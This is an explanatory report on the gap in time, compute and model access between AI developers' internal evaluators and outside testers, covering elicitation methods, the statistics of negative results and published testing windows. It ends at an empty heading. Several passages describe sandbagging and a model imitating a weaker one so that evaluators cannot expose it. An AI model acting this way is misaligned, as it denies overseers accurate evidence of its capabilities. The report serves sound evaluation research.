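# The gap in time, compute and model access between AI developers' own evaluators and outside testers

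## What capability elicitation is and who tests frontier models

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose models of their day. The companies that build them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have internal teams that test them for dangerous abilities before release. Many developers also give access to outside testers, who may be individuals or organisations such as the non-profit METR, the firm Apollo Research and the British government's AI Security Institute. Outside testers have usually had less time and computing power (compute) than the internal team, and a more restricted version of the model. These differences matter because a model's test score depends partly on how much effort the tester put into capability elicitation, the work of bringing out the model's abilities.

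### Why a score depends on effort

A language model takes in text and produces text. To act on a computer, it needs a harness, also called a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools and memory and runs it in a loop. The harness passes the task to the model, then runs each command the model writes and returns the result until the model submits an answer.

Suppose a tester gives a model ten attempts to break into a practice server. All ten fail, and the tester finds from the transcripts that a bug in the harness cut off the end of the instructions. With the bug fixed, the model refuses every time because its developer trained it to turn down anything that looks like hacking. The tester then obtains a version that does not refuse. It succeeds three times out of ten, but it often submits its first answer unchecked, with most of its text allowance unused. Adding a line to the prompt that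 reminds it to check raises the score to seven. The score has risen from zero to seven without anyone teaching the model anything about breaking into servers.

The numbers are made up, but all three faults appear in METR's (2024) guidelines for evaluators as examples of "spurious" failures, which can distort a score badly, have little to do with underlying ability and need only a small fix. METR distinguished these from "real" failures, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical concept, which have no obvious fix. It also noted that an agent that checks every step may run out of budget before it finishes, and that a fix that helps on one set of tasks can do harm on another. METR advised evaluators to fix spurious failures even during the final test, but to work on real ones only with practice tasks and then count any that remain against the model. It presented this scheme as informed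 guesswork that it had not yet confirmed by experiment.

The elicitation gap is the difference between the score a tester obtained from a model, *s*, and the score that the best available effort would obtain, *s\**. The gap is therefore *s\** − *s*. If a better-equipped team could get nine successes out of ten, a tester who got three would have left a gap of six. When a test misses a capability that the model has, the result is a false negative. Nobody observes *s\** directly, so testers know only the best score so far. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, defines a capability evaluation in *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* as one that yields an upper bound on the scores particular models will achieve, and treats the success of elicitation as "a messy empirical question". The British government's AI Security Institute conceded in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier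 AI systems* that its testers had a long way to go before they could claim to come near the ceiling open to a well-motivated actor.

Elicitation can also overstate a model's capability. A tester who tunes prompts on tasks later used in the test will get an inflated score, so the institute keeps its tuning tasks separate from its test tasks.

### The tools of elicitation

Prompting, the careful design of the model's input, is the method that takes the fewest resources. Testers can also adjust settings such as temperature, which controls how varied the output is, build a better harness, let the model try repeatedly, or use more compute for each answer.

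Fine-tuning is additional training on a chosen set of examples. It changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. A tester can fine-tune a model only if they have its weights or the developer provides a fine-tuning service.

Released models refuse many harmful requests, and a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have done the task. Developers therefore make helpful-only variants, which *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (OpenAI, 2025) describes as models that answer any request, even a harmful one. OpenAI's "railfree" versions serve a similar purpose. A tester without such a variant has to get around the safeguards first, which leaves less time to test the capability itself.

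Training also produces a series of saved versions, or checkpoints, and the one a tester receives may differ from the one the public gets. Some developers are trying a shortcut in which they test a nearby checkpoint, then use automated measurements to confirm that later changes stayed within bounds. In *Frontier Capability Assessments*, the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, judged these techniques not yet reliable.

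Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers often hide this chain of thought from outsiders or show them only a summary. Reading it can help a tester catch sandbagging, in which a model performs below its ability, either as its own strategy or because someone trained it to. For that reason, OpenAI let several of the organisations that tested GPT-5 read its reasoning directly.

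### Why developers test before release

Developers mainly test whether a model can help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, carry out cyberattacks, or act autonomously, especially by doing AI research without human direction. Many set capability thresholds in advance in published safety frameworks. A threshold describes an ability that would pose an intolerable risk without sufficient safeguards, such as helping people with basic technical training make and use a biological weapon. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds such thresholds in nine companies' policies, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

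The tests vary a great deal in cost. The cheapest compares a new model's benchmark scores with those of an older model that the developer has already judged safe enough to release. If the new model is stronger, the developer can test whether it helps with a bottleneck, a skill whose absence now stops most would-be attackers. For example, if experts think laboratory technique holds novices back, the developer tests whether the model can guide a novice through the laboratory protocols. The most expensive tests simulate a long stretch of an attack, using harmless stand-ins, and compare people who have the model with people who do not.

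The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes how the results then inform the release decision in two stages. The developer first checks whether the model crosses a threshold. If it does, the developer adds safeguards, tests them and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. After a false negative, the developer skips this second stage and can release a model with a dangerous capability without the safeguards it needs. The Forum notes that developers may err towards extra testing for this reason.

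How hard testers should try is more difficult to settle. The Forum says they should elicit what realistic adversaries could with their resources and techniques. METR also wanted tests to cover moderate improvements to a model, because a thief or an employee might retrain it and because many people will try many approaches after release. METR's further reason was that an external evaluator may worry that the developer has adjusted the model to fail the particular test while keeping most of the ability, and active elicitation makes this harder to do.

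### Outside testers and their terms

Outside testers need the developer's permission to test a model before release. OpenAI describes three ways it works with them. In independent evaluations, outsiders apply their own methods to a model. In methodology reviews, they examine the developer's methods and evidence. OpenAI chose this form for its open-weight gpt-oss models because few organizations outside the large laboratories have the infrastructure for the fine-tuning experiments involved. In the third form, specialists such as biologists may try the model on realistic tasks from their field and report how much it helped.

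METR, the best-known of the non-profits, studies whether developers are on track to lose control of AI agents, meaning models that act over many steps. It relies on donations and also has funding from the AI Security Institute and a contract with the European AI Office. It refuses gifts from employees of frontier companies and takes no money from the companies themselves, though it uses large amounts of free model access from them. Most of the evaluations listed in METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* were partnerships with developers. The exceptions were evaluations of Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen, which METR did without the companies' involvement.

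Apollo Research, which specialises in scheming (covert pursuit by a model of goals its developers did not intend), by contrast asks developers for a fair market price, according to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). It refuses any fee that depends on the outcome and removes staff from evaluations of developers in which they have a financial interest. In January 2026 it announced its conversion from a non-profit project into a public benefit corporation (a company with a stated social mission), with outside investors and a separate product arm. Other specialists that have tested OpenAI's models include SecureBio, in biology, and Irregular, in cyber security. OpenAI says that it offers all its outside assessors payment, in money or free use of its models, that some decline, and that no payment depends on results. Refusing a fee removes one incentive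 to please the developer, but outside testers still need the developer to invite them back.

Governments fund their own testers, which can draw on classified knowledge that private testers lack. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025) has tested models before and after release. Its American counterpart, part of the Commerce Department, was until recently the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and with Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, as MeriTalk reported in *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Developers often give it models with reduced or removed safeguards, and the agreements allow for work in classified settings, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

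The American body is insecure despite its public funding. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, put its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's. The centre, since renamed CAISSI, had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. Former officials said that the administration had asked its leaders to report informally to a White House office. The Trump administration had also asked American developers not to share new models with the British institute before release, then reversed itself, according to a Telegraph story summarised in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

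Private testers work under confidentiality rules before and after they see a model, so they may know more than they can publish. OpenAI requires non-disclosure agreements and reviews publications for confidentiality and accuracy. The contract excerpts it has published treat the outputs of unreleased models, the tester's own work product and the terms of the agreement as confidential. One excerpt allows non-commercial research based on the publicly released version. Testers also set their own rules. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes giving each unreleased model an animal codename and letting only the researchers on that evaluation see its outputs. METR staff who comment on a developer must rely only on public information.

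### What can be unequal

Developers and outsiders can differ in at least eight resources, and a tester may have plenty of one and little of another.

| Resource | Why it affects a result |
|---|---|
| Time | Testers need time to read transcripts, find faults and run the test again. The access window, the calendar period in which an outsider can use a model before release, may contain much less working time than its dates suggest. |
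| Compute | More compute pays for longer attempts, more of them, and training runs. |
| Model variants | A helpful-only variant separates inability from refusal, and a late checkpoint resembles the released model more closely. |
| Fine-tuning rights | Retraining can bring out abilities that prompts leave hidden. |
| Depth of access | Black-box testers see only inputs and outputs. Grey-box testers have some internal data or can fine-tune. White-box testers have full use of the weights, of the activations (the model's internal signals as it runs) and of the gradients that guide training. |
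| Information | Training details, earlier results and known weaknesses tell a tester where to look. For facts out of sight, a tester depends on an attestation, a formal statement from the developer. |
| Staff | Good elicitation takes engineers, and judging a biological or cyber result takes specialists. |
| Knowledge of the harness | The internal team knows which tools and prompts suit its model, while an outsider may have to discover them during the test. |

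How useful each of these resources is depends on the others. A team can do little with fine-tuning rights if the testing window is too short for a training run, or with white-box access if nobody on the team can analyse activations.

### Independent check or spot audit

Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, founded the institute AVERI in January 2026 on the principle that AI companies should not "grade their own homework", as Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) puts it. Under that principle, an independent check has to produce a separate judgement strong enough to sustain or overturn a developer's claim. If a developer states that its model cannot take a novice through the making of a pathogen, an independent checker must be able to determine for itself whether that is true, with enough elicitation for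 its answer to stand even if the developer disagreed.

A spot audit is more modest. It can expose faults at the points it examines, but it does not show that the whole system is sound. Testers and developers have described outside work in terms closer to a spot audit. The AI Security Institute spoke of a "snapshot" of a system and thought the science was too new for certification. The Frontier Model Forum holds that third-party assessments complement rather than replace a developer's internal safety processes. Some testers now want much closer access. Apollo Research argued in September 2026 for embedded assessment, in which outsiders work with a developer's internal systems, staff and documents, usually on site.

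A fault that an outside tester demonstrates is a fault whether the tester serves as an independent checker or a spot auditor. The role matters when the tester finds nothing, because an independent checker's null result would support the developer's claim, while a spot auditor's applies only to the points it examined.

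## What a test with limited effort can confirm or refute

One valid success at a task, such as breaking into a practice server, refutes the claim that a model cannot do it. If the model fails ten times, it may lack the ability, or its testers may have used the wrong prompt, tools or training, so the failures support the claim only to the extent that the test would have detected the ability. A score obtained with limited effort is therefore a lower bound on *s\**, the best obtainable score.

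In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that a model's failure on a test is weak evidence that it lacks a capability, because testers have no principled way to tell whether they have drawn out its best performance. More training or a better harness can turn failure into success. On one cyber benchmark, a new harness raised the share of a class of software flaws that GPT-4 Turbo exploited from 5% to 71%. They add that a model that narrowly fails every component of a dangerous task might still complete the whole task, because it may pick up missing skills from material in its prompt.

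Software engineers have argued over the same point for decades. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote in 1972 that testing can show that a program has bugs but never that it has none. Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004), in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, replied that a long test without failures should still make an engineer more confident. Both can be right, because a test that finds no problem is evidence, but not proof, that none exists. Bayes' rule can be used to calculate how strong that evidence is.

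### How far a failure should shift belief

Suppose there is a 30% probability, before testing, that a model has capability X, and that the test never reports X in a model that lacks it. The detection rate, *d*, is the probability that the test finds X when the model has it. The probability that the model has X although the test found nothing is then:

P(X | nothing found) = 0.3 × (1 − *d*) / [0.3 × (1 − *d*) + 0.7]

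If 300 of 1,000 such models have X, a test with a 40% detection rate finds X in 120 of them and misses it in 180. It finds nothing in the 700 models without X, so 180 of its 880 negative results, about 20%, are wrong. A test with a 90% detection rate misses X in 30 models, so about 4% of its 730 negative results are wrong. A negative result from the weaker test lowers the probability that a model has X from 30% to about 20%, which would rarely justify a different decision. If the starting probability were 70%, a negative result would lower it to 58% with the weaker test and 19% with the stronger one.

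How low the probability of danger must be before a model is released depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares the harm from releasing a dangerous model with the harm from an unnecessary delay. If a dangerous release is 100 times as harmful, the developer should release only when the odds that the model is dangerous are at most 1 to 100. If the probability of danger is 30% before testing, a negative result lowers the odds enough only if the test's detection rate is at least about 98%.

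Few testers know their detection rate. To measure it, Kaur proposes a positive control, a reference model known to have the capability. The tester runs the whole procedure on this model and counts how often it detects the capability. Kaur notes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the resulting rate. However, if the model under test recognises evaluations and holds back while the reference model does not, the measured detection rate will be too high.

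Testing in stages can lower the detection rate further. The AI Security Institute has piloted a system that begins with automated tests lasting a few days. Concerning or surprising results lead to a week or two of partly manual work and then, if necessary, several weeks of expert testing. This saves effort, but experts may never test for a capability that the automated tests miss. If the automated stage detects 40% of dangerous capabilities and the later stages examine only what it flags, the whole sequence cannot detect more than 40%.

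### How many attempts are enough

The detection rate depends partly on the number of attempts. If a model succeeds at a task with probability *p* on each attempt, the probability that *n* independent attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Attempts, all failures | Highest success rate still plausible (95% confidence) | Chance of at least one success if the true rate is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 10% |
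| 20 | 14% | 18% |
| 100 | 3% | 63% |
| 300 | 1% | 95% |

The middle column gives the success rate at which there would still be a 5% chance that every attempt fails. A model that fails ten times in a row could therefore still have a success rate of one in four. Rarer successes take many more attempts to detect. By Kaur's figures, a 95% chance of seeing at least one success takes about 3,000 attempts if the success rate is 0.1%, and about 30,000 if it is 0.01%. A tester can run that many short questions, but hardly that many tasks that each take an agent hours.

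A 1% success rate can be dangerous if an attacker can try 1,000 times and recognise which attempts worked, as a hacker often can. Rare behaviour also matters in practice once the public sends a model billions of queries. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict such behaviour from small tests. They measured the probability that each query would produce a harmful answer, even if no sampled answer had been harmful. They then fitted a line to the ten highest probabilities, on a transformed scale, and extended it to larger numbers of queries. When they used 900 queries about dangerous chemical and biological substances to forecast the risk for 90,000, 86% of their forecasts fell within a factor of ten of the true risk.

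Most of those experiments used the probabilities the model assigns to its possible outputs, which testers with black-box access usually cannot see. The forecasts also assume that later queries resemble the test queries, so they do not cover an attacker who finds a better method.

The table assumes that attempts are independent, but often they are not. If a tester writes 100 prompts as four families of 25 close variants, the model will tend to respond similarly to prompts in the same family. With a modest correlation of 0.1 within families, Kaur's correction leaves the equivalent of about 29 independent prompts. This raises the highest plausible success rate after 100 failures from 3% to roughly 10%. An expert who sends 100 messages and adapts each to the last reply has, in Kaur's terms, run one trial. That trial can still provide strong evidence. If an expert's campaign succeeds against 90%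 of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones, one failed campaign cuts the odds that the model is dangerous by a factor of nine. If it succeeds against both equally often, a failure provides no evidence either way.

More attempts also do not fix a bad setup. If the harness cuts off a model's instructions, the model will keep failing however many times the test is run. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the tester's prompts, tools and model version allow X to appear, and that a model with X then succeeds on 1% of attempts. If the tester starts with a 30% probability that the model has X, 20 failures lower it to 28% and 300 failures lower it to 18.4%. Further failures cannot lower it below 17.6%. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, accordingly treats a capability claim that omits the elicitation setup as a claim about a testing configuration.

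Kaur disputes the view that negative results are nearly worthless. When testers want to know whether a model gives harmful answers 1% or 0.5% of the time, finding no harmful answers in 520 prompts provides 1.4 times as much evidence as finding one. If the rates are 0.01% and 0.005%, finding one provides about 26 times as much evidence as finding none. Both comparisons concern a rate under one fixed procedure. Kaur also gives a negative result almost no weight on whether a model could do something under any procedure at all, and so disagrees with Barnett and Thiergart less than it seems.

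### How a test finds a capability that is not there

Giving a model many attempts makes a test more likely to detect a rare ability, but also more likely to count a failure as a success. If an automatic grader wrongly accepts 1% of failed attempts, then 100 failed attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one false success. A model may also succeed because it saw the answer in training or exploited a flaw in the task. Fine-tuning can teach an ability that the tester meant only to reveal. Redwood Research gives the example of testing whether a model can behave safely until the year 2024 appears in its prompt. Even GPT-2, a weak early model, could probably learn this if trained directly on it.

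A correctly scored success can also mislead if the task is a poor substitute for the real danger. The Frontier Model Forum advises reviewers to ask whether "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model searches a computer for a hidden piece of text, measure the ability to attack real systems or only the ability to solve puzzles. A test of knowledge about pathogens may likewise measure only general knowledge of microbiology.

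False alarms weaken the evidence from a positive result. Suppose the test with a 40% detection rate also wrongly reports X in 5% of models that lack it. A positive result then raises the probability that a model has X from 30% to 77%. If the probability was 5% beforehand, a positive result raises it to 30%, so most such reports will be wrong.

False successes are usually easier to correct than false failures, because other people can inspect the exploit or protocol the model produced and try to repeat the result. The transcript of a failure may reveal a bug, but it cannot show what a better setup would have achieved. Repeating tests also takes time, and in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) expect longer access to reduce both kinds of error.

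### When a second failure adds something

Suppose a developer's internal test detects a capability 80% of the time when it is present, an outside test detects it 60% of the time, and both find nothing. The internal result alone lowers the probability that the model has the capability from the usual 30% to 7.9%. If the two tests miss capabilities independently, the outside result lowers it further, to 3.3%. If the outside tester runs a weaker selection of the internal team's own tests, and so could find only what that team would have found anyway, the probability stays at 7.9%.

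The outsider's overall detection rate is the same in both cases. The value of its result depends on its detection rate for capabilities that the internal team missed. A specialist group that detects only 30% of capabilities overall, but three-quarters of those the internal team missed, would bring the probability down to 2.1%.

Bloomfield and Littlewood worked through a similar problem for the safety of computer-based systems, using a safety claim with two supporting arguments. Each argument left 10% doubt even if its assumptions held, and each had a 10% chance of resting on false assumptions. One argument alone gave 81% confidence in the claim. Two arguments gave 89.1% if their assumptions failed independently, 85.5% if there was a 5% chance that both sets of assumptions were false, and 81% if they always failed together. The two-argument figures are cautious because the calculation gave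 two sound arguments no more credit than one.

Bloomfield and Littlewood also warned against assuming independence. They cited research that found physicists had overstated the accuracy of their measurements of physical constants for more than a century, despite the variety of people and methods involved.

Outside testers' work can fail for the same reasons as the internal team's. They may receive the same unsuitable checkpoint, use a harness the developer supplied, or rely on the same public benchmarks. A model that sandbags whenever it recognises a test may also do so for both teams.

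*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) analyses the worst case of this possibility mathematically. Each evaluator can tell some inputs apart and not others. An AI model that can draw all of the evaluator's distinctions, and more, can answer as if it drew only those. Adding another evaluator helps only if that evaluator can draw a distinction that the existing ones cannot. If a strong model imitates a weaker one exactly, no test of its behaviour will expose it. The analysis assumes that the model has accurate information about how its evaluator perceives things and can work out the right replies. The paper does not estimate how likely real models are to behave this way, and it leaves open that fine-tuning might remove the concealment.

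The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes replication, in which outsiders rerun the developer's tests, from assessments in which they apply their own methods. It says that agreement between independent parties using different methods strengthens confidence. Replication can expose a scoring bug or a result that depends on the exact wording of a prompt, but an exact copy of a test has the same blind spots as the original.

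### Four claims and what a short test can do with them

| Developer's claim | What an outside test can refute | What it can confirm |
|---|---|---|
| The model lacks capability X. | One valid success refutes the claim. | Failure supports the claim in proportion to the test's detection rate, and only for attackers no better equipped than the tester. |
| The model has capability X. | Failure refutes little, since the developer may have elicited more. | One valid success confirms the claim. A stated success rate takes repeated attempts. |
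| The safeguards prevent X. | One repeatable bypass refutes a claim of complete protection. A claim about a rate takes a count. | Failure supports the claim for the attacks tried, on the version tested. |
| Internal results are accurate. | A higher outside score refutes the claim that the internal score was the maximum. A faithful rerun can expose a wrong figure. | A matching rerun supports the reported figure. A test with a different setup seldom can. |

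A developer that says its model cannot help with an attack usually means that certain attackers could not get useful help from it. Redwood Research argues that testers can support such a claim if they are more capable than the attackers they stand in for. A team of 100 full-time contractors may be larger and more skilled than the likely pool of lone terrorists, but it cannot match everyone who works on openly available models. A few people with a week of restricted access can stand in only for attackers with very few resources. Barnett and Thiergart add that evaluators may be unable to match a state, and that attackers who steal a model's weights escape many of the limits that the comparison assumed.

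*Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) describes how a developer might argue that a model lacks a cyber capability. It calls for a written record of the elicitation, an independent review of that record, and transcripts of individual runs. Evidence from fine-tuning can strengthen the argument, though fine-tuning may still miss a latent ability. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) requires elicitation that comes close to the model's best possible performance, or a reliable way to extrapolate to it from the observed score. An outsider who cannot repeat months of elicitation may still find a flaw in the developer's records.

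Outside testers can more easily examine the narrower claim that a new model is no more capable than one already judged safe. They can give both models the same tests, so a weakness in the harness will often lower both scores. But it may not lower them equally, and a new model that needs different tools could look weaker than it is.

A claim that a model has a capability matters when a developer announces that the model has crossed a threshold and adds safeguards. An outsider's failure to reproduce the finding is not a good reason to remove those safeguards. If the developer also reports a success rate, the outsider needs a larger sample to check it. With 60 successes in 100 independent attempts, the 95% interval runs from about 50% to 70%. That interval applies only to tasks like those in the test, as Barnett and Thiergart note.

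Outside testers are well placed to refute strong claims about safeguards because they can demonstrate a bypass on the version the public will use. A bypass counts only if the help it yields is actually harmful. Failure to find one is weaker evidence that the safeguards work. The Frontier Model Forum accepts that the most dangerous attacks may be discovered only after release, when many different adversaries try the system. Charnock and colleagues report that testers with one to three weeks of access can often find only obvious vulnerabilities.

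Developers' frameworks do not always specify what outside testers should check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer a score of 10% for third-party replication of its safeguard tests. That developer's framework mentioned external experts only as a supplement to its own security teams and did not describe their methods.

The accuracy of internal results is hardest to judge from outside, because two honest teams can get different scores. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that small differences in implementation, model version or the timing of requests can change a result substantially, and that public reports often omit the details needed to verify it. To rerun a test faithfully, outside testers need nearly the same checkpoint, along with the prompts, harness and scoring rules. Developers may be unwilling to share these. Even if they do, some variation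 will remain because models do not always give the same answer twice.

Kaur notes that Anthropic, in its report on Claude 2, counted 4 of 328 prompts as having produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. That gives a plausible range of 0.33% to 3.09% of prompts. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt and did not say how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, so nobody can calculate from the report how often a user would receive a harmful response. An outsider with the transcripts could find out by counting the harmful responses.

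Developers can offer attestations in place of such records, which takes less effort. Charnock and colleagues cite one in which OpenAI assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. Such an assurance has some value because a false one would expose the developer to embarrassment or worse. But it does not let the tester check whether the internal team used an adequate harness or left out an unfavourable run. Tests through an external interface have the same limit, which is one reason *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) argues for embedded assessment.

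### Safety margins

Developers can allow for missed capability by acting before a score reaches the danger level. Suppose a model that scores 60% on some test is dangerous. A developer with a safety margin of 20 points would act at 40%. A score below 40% then rules out danger only if the elicitation gap is less than 20 points and the test measures the danger properly.

Testers can only estimate the gap between a model's measured score and its best possible score from past improvements in elicitation. A new harness for GPT-4 Turbo added 66 points, far more than a 20-point margin would have covered. A margin that suits the internal team may also be too narrow for an outside tester. If a model's best possible score is 65%, the internal team might get 50% and report a concern, while an outside tester with less time might get 35%, which looks safe by the same rule. Weaker tests need wider margins,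 so a developer that applies the same margin to both results will overestimate what the outside result shows.

Some margins are meant to cover future models too. Testers look for a precursor, a milder capability they expect to appear before the dangerous one, and treat further development as safe while the precursor is absent. Barnett and Thiergart found this idea stated openly in the first versions of Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's safety frameworks. They object that the dangerous capability may follow the precursor too soon for the next scheduled test to catch it, or may appear at the same time because the two have a common cause. A new elicitation method could also raise both capabilities at once in a model the developer has already tested.

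Sandbagging is a different problem because the model's own behaviour determines the size of the gap. Developers may notice if a model does unexpectedly badly on one kind of task, but Redwood Research points out that this check works less well when nobody knows what performance to expect. Wider margins help only up to a point, since they also flag more harmless models. Once a model's score falls inside the margin, the developer can no longer rely on the claim that it lacks the capability, and has to run stronger tests or depend on safeguards.

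## How much time and access outside testers have been given

Most outside tests of frontier models before release have lasted between three days and three weeks, judging by the periods developers and testers have published. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI describes at least 20 business days, or four working weeks, as appropriate for most such tests. The versions of the models that outside testers could use have varied as much as the time they were given.

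### The published record

*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the Substack writer miclchen, lists testing periods taken from testers' reports and from system cards, the documents developers publish with new models. The list ends with GPT-5.5 in April 2026. miclchen used Claude Opus 4.6 for the research and checked and corrected parts of it, so some entries may be wrong. Other documents support at least two entries. METR reported receiving an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5 a week before release, and Charnock and colleagues, working from Anthropic's system card, also found that outsiders had a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

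The last row of the table below comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), and the others come from miclchen's list. The weekday counts are based on five-day weeks, with no adjustment for public holidays.

| Model and release date | Outside tester | Published period | Weekdays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, February 2024 | Several groups | "A number of weeks" | Unknown |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Individual experts | About two and a half months from the first snapshots to release | Unknown for each person |
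| o1-mini and o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 12 days and 6 days | 9 and 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | Most of the work in one week | 5 |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | 5 |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days or three weeks | 15 at most |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks of work, with access from four weeks before release | 15 of work, 20 before release |
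| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI | Access from 7 days before release | 5 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | CAISI | One week | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | CAISI | One week | 5 |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | 6 |
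| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Apollo Research | 3 days | 3 at most |

METR had about a week with OpenAI's models in 2024, three weeks in mid-2025, and two weeks after that. No 2026 entry is much longer than a week. The 2026 entries concern different testers doing different work, so they don't establish that developers have cut access. For example, a set of biology questions takes less time to run than a series of tasks that each take an agent hours.

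### Calendar time and working time

The dates in such a list tend to overstate how long testers could work. CAISI's one-week window for Claude Opus 4.5 included "at least 2–3 days of red-teaming", in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. Apollo Research received its first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 twelve days before release and a second two days later. According to miclchen, Apollo indicated that its real testing window was shorter than those dates suggest. Apollo decided that the experiments it needed would take too long and gave no formal assessment.

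METR received a first checkpoint of GPT-5 on 10 July 2025, and OpenAI released the model on 7 August. That left 20 weekdays before the release, counting 10 July, but METR shared its preliminary results on 1 August. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it had a first checkpoint on 4 November and preliminary findings on 14 November. Results can affect a release decision only if they reach the developer before it is made, so the useful part of a testing window ends some days before the launch.

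Even the published figures can be ambiguous. OpenAI's system card for o3 gives the length of METR's testing as 15 days, while METR's report gives three weeks. The figures agree if OpenAI counted working days, but differ by almost a week if it counted calendar days.

Testers also lose time when the model changes, because a new checkpoint may behave differently and they have to decide which tests to repeat. SecureBio had two checkpoints of GPT-5.5 in its eight days. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that UK AISI found a fault in the same model's safeguards and OpenAI said it had fixed the fault, but the institute could not properly test whether the final configuration worked. OpenAI's own testing was then the only evidence that the fix had succeeded.

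Outside testers can do much of their preparation before they get access to a model, so three days with finished tests could easily be more useful than a week spent building them. OpenAI says that the four private firms that attacked GPT-6 Astra's safeguards already knew its policies and scoring criteria from working on several earlier launches. UK AISI reused an existing set of alignment tests on Astra, alongside a new one based on recent incidents.

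Fast access to the model also helps. Apollo's tests of Astra lasted three days and included 30,000 runs of one simulated research task, enough to detect behaviour that occurred in fewer than 1 in 500 runs. But more runs do not give testers more time to invent new situations or find out why a model behaved as it did. Apollo cited the limited testing time as one reason to conclude little from the low rates of misbehaviour it saw.

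UK AISI's work on Astra suggests that when time is short, tests of a model acting as an agent go unfinished. The institute completed four sets of questions about how far people could monitor Astra's reasoning. It did not complete the agent tests, which come closer to the situation that worries developers.

### What the record leaves out

miclchen listed only cases with a published duration and warns that many models had outside testing of undisclosed length. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI gives Apollo's three days and describes UK AISI's time only as limited. It gives no number of days for SecureBio, for the cyber security firm Irregular or for the four private firms. METR tested Claude Mythos 5.1, the version of Claude Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards for vetted users, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, discusses a METR report on its successor. Knowing that METR tested a model does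 not tell a reader how long it had.

These omissions could bias the table in either direction. Testers have most reason to state how much time they had when it was too short, because that can excuse limited results. Both remarks about time in OpenAI's account of Astra appear beside a tester's caveats. If this pattern is general, typical testing windows are longer than the table suggests. But developers have a reason to publish long windows and omit short ones, which would make typical windows shorter than the table suggests. The published cases don't show which effect is larger.

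Most entries also give no headcount, so three days of testing could mean the work of two people or of twenty. One exception is Microsoft, which put more than 70 experts on GPT-5 for several weeks, though as OpenAI's largest investor it is hardly an independent tester.

### The 20-day yardstick

Two documents from 2025 use the figure of 20 business days. Appendix 3.4 of the EU Code, published that July, treats it as the appropriate minimum for most systemic risks and most evaluation methods. The AEF-1 standard, which sets out the AI Evaluator Forum's minimum conditions for outside evaluations, is slightly less strict. It describes 20 business days as "often necessary" when testers assess "substantially novel systems", so a small update might need fewer.

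METR's three weeks with GPT-5 was three-quarters of the Code's minimum, though METR may have had 20 days if its access lasted until the day before release, which is unclear. UK AISI had about a quarter of the minimum for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 15% for Claude Opus 4.6, and Apollo had 15% for GPT-6 Astra. Some testers of Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o may also have had 20 days, but the developers did not publish exact periods. Several of the shorter access periods came before the Code existed, and the later ones do not automatically breach it because its wording allows exceptions.

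Charnock and colleagues say that with three weeks or less, testers usually cannot design new methods, build a harness for the model or rerun tests that failed, so they have to rely on public benchmarks and prompting techniques they already know. With longer access, they can write tests for the specific model, fix faults and collect enough attempts to make the results statistically sound. The comparison assumes the same number of staff in both cases, so that more days mean more hours of expert work.

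Longer testing periods require the developer to assign staff to support the testers, and it may have to postpone a release. A model can also change a good deal in 20 business days, so the testers may finish with results about a version that nobody will use. Unless a developer is willing to hold back a finished model, it can give outsiders a long time with early versions or a short time with a nearly final one. The experts who tested GPT-4o had a long time with early versions, working with snapshots from early March 2024 until after the release in May. Apollo had a short time with a nearly final version of GPT-6 Astra.

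### Which versions testers could use

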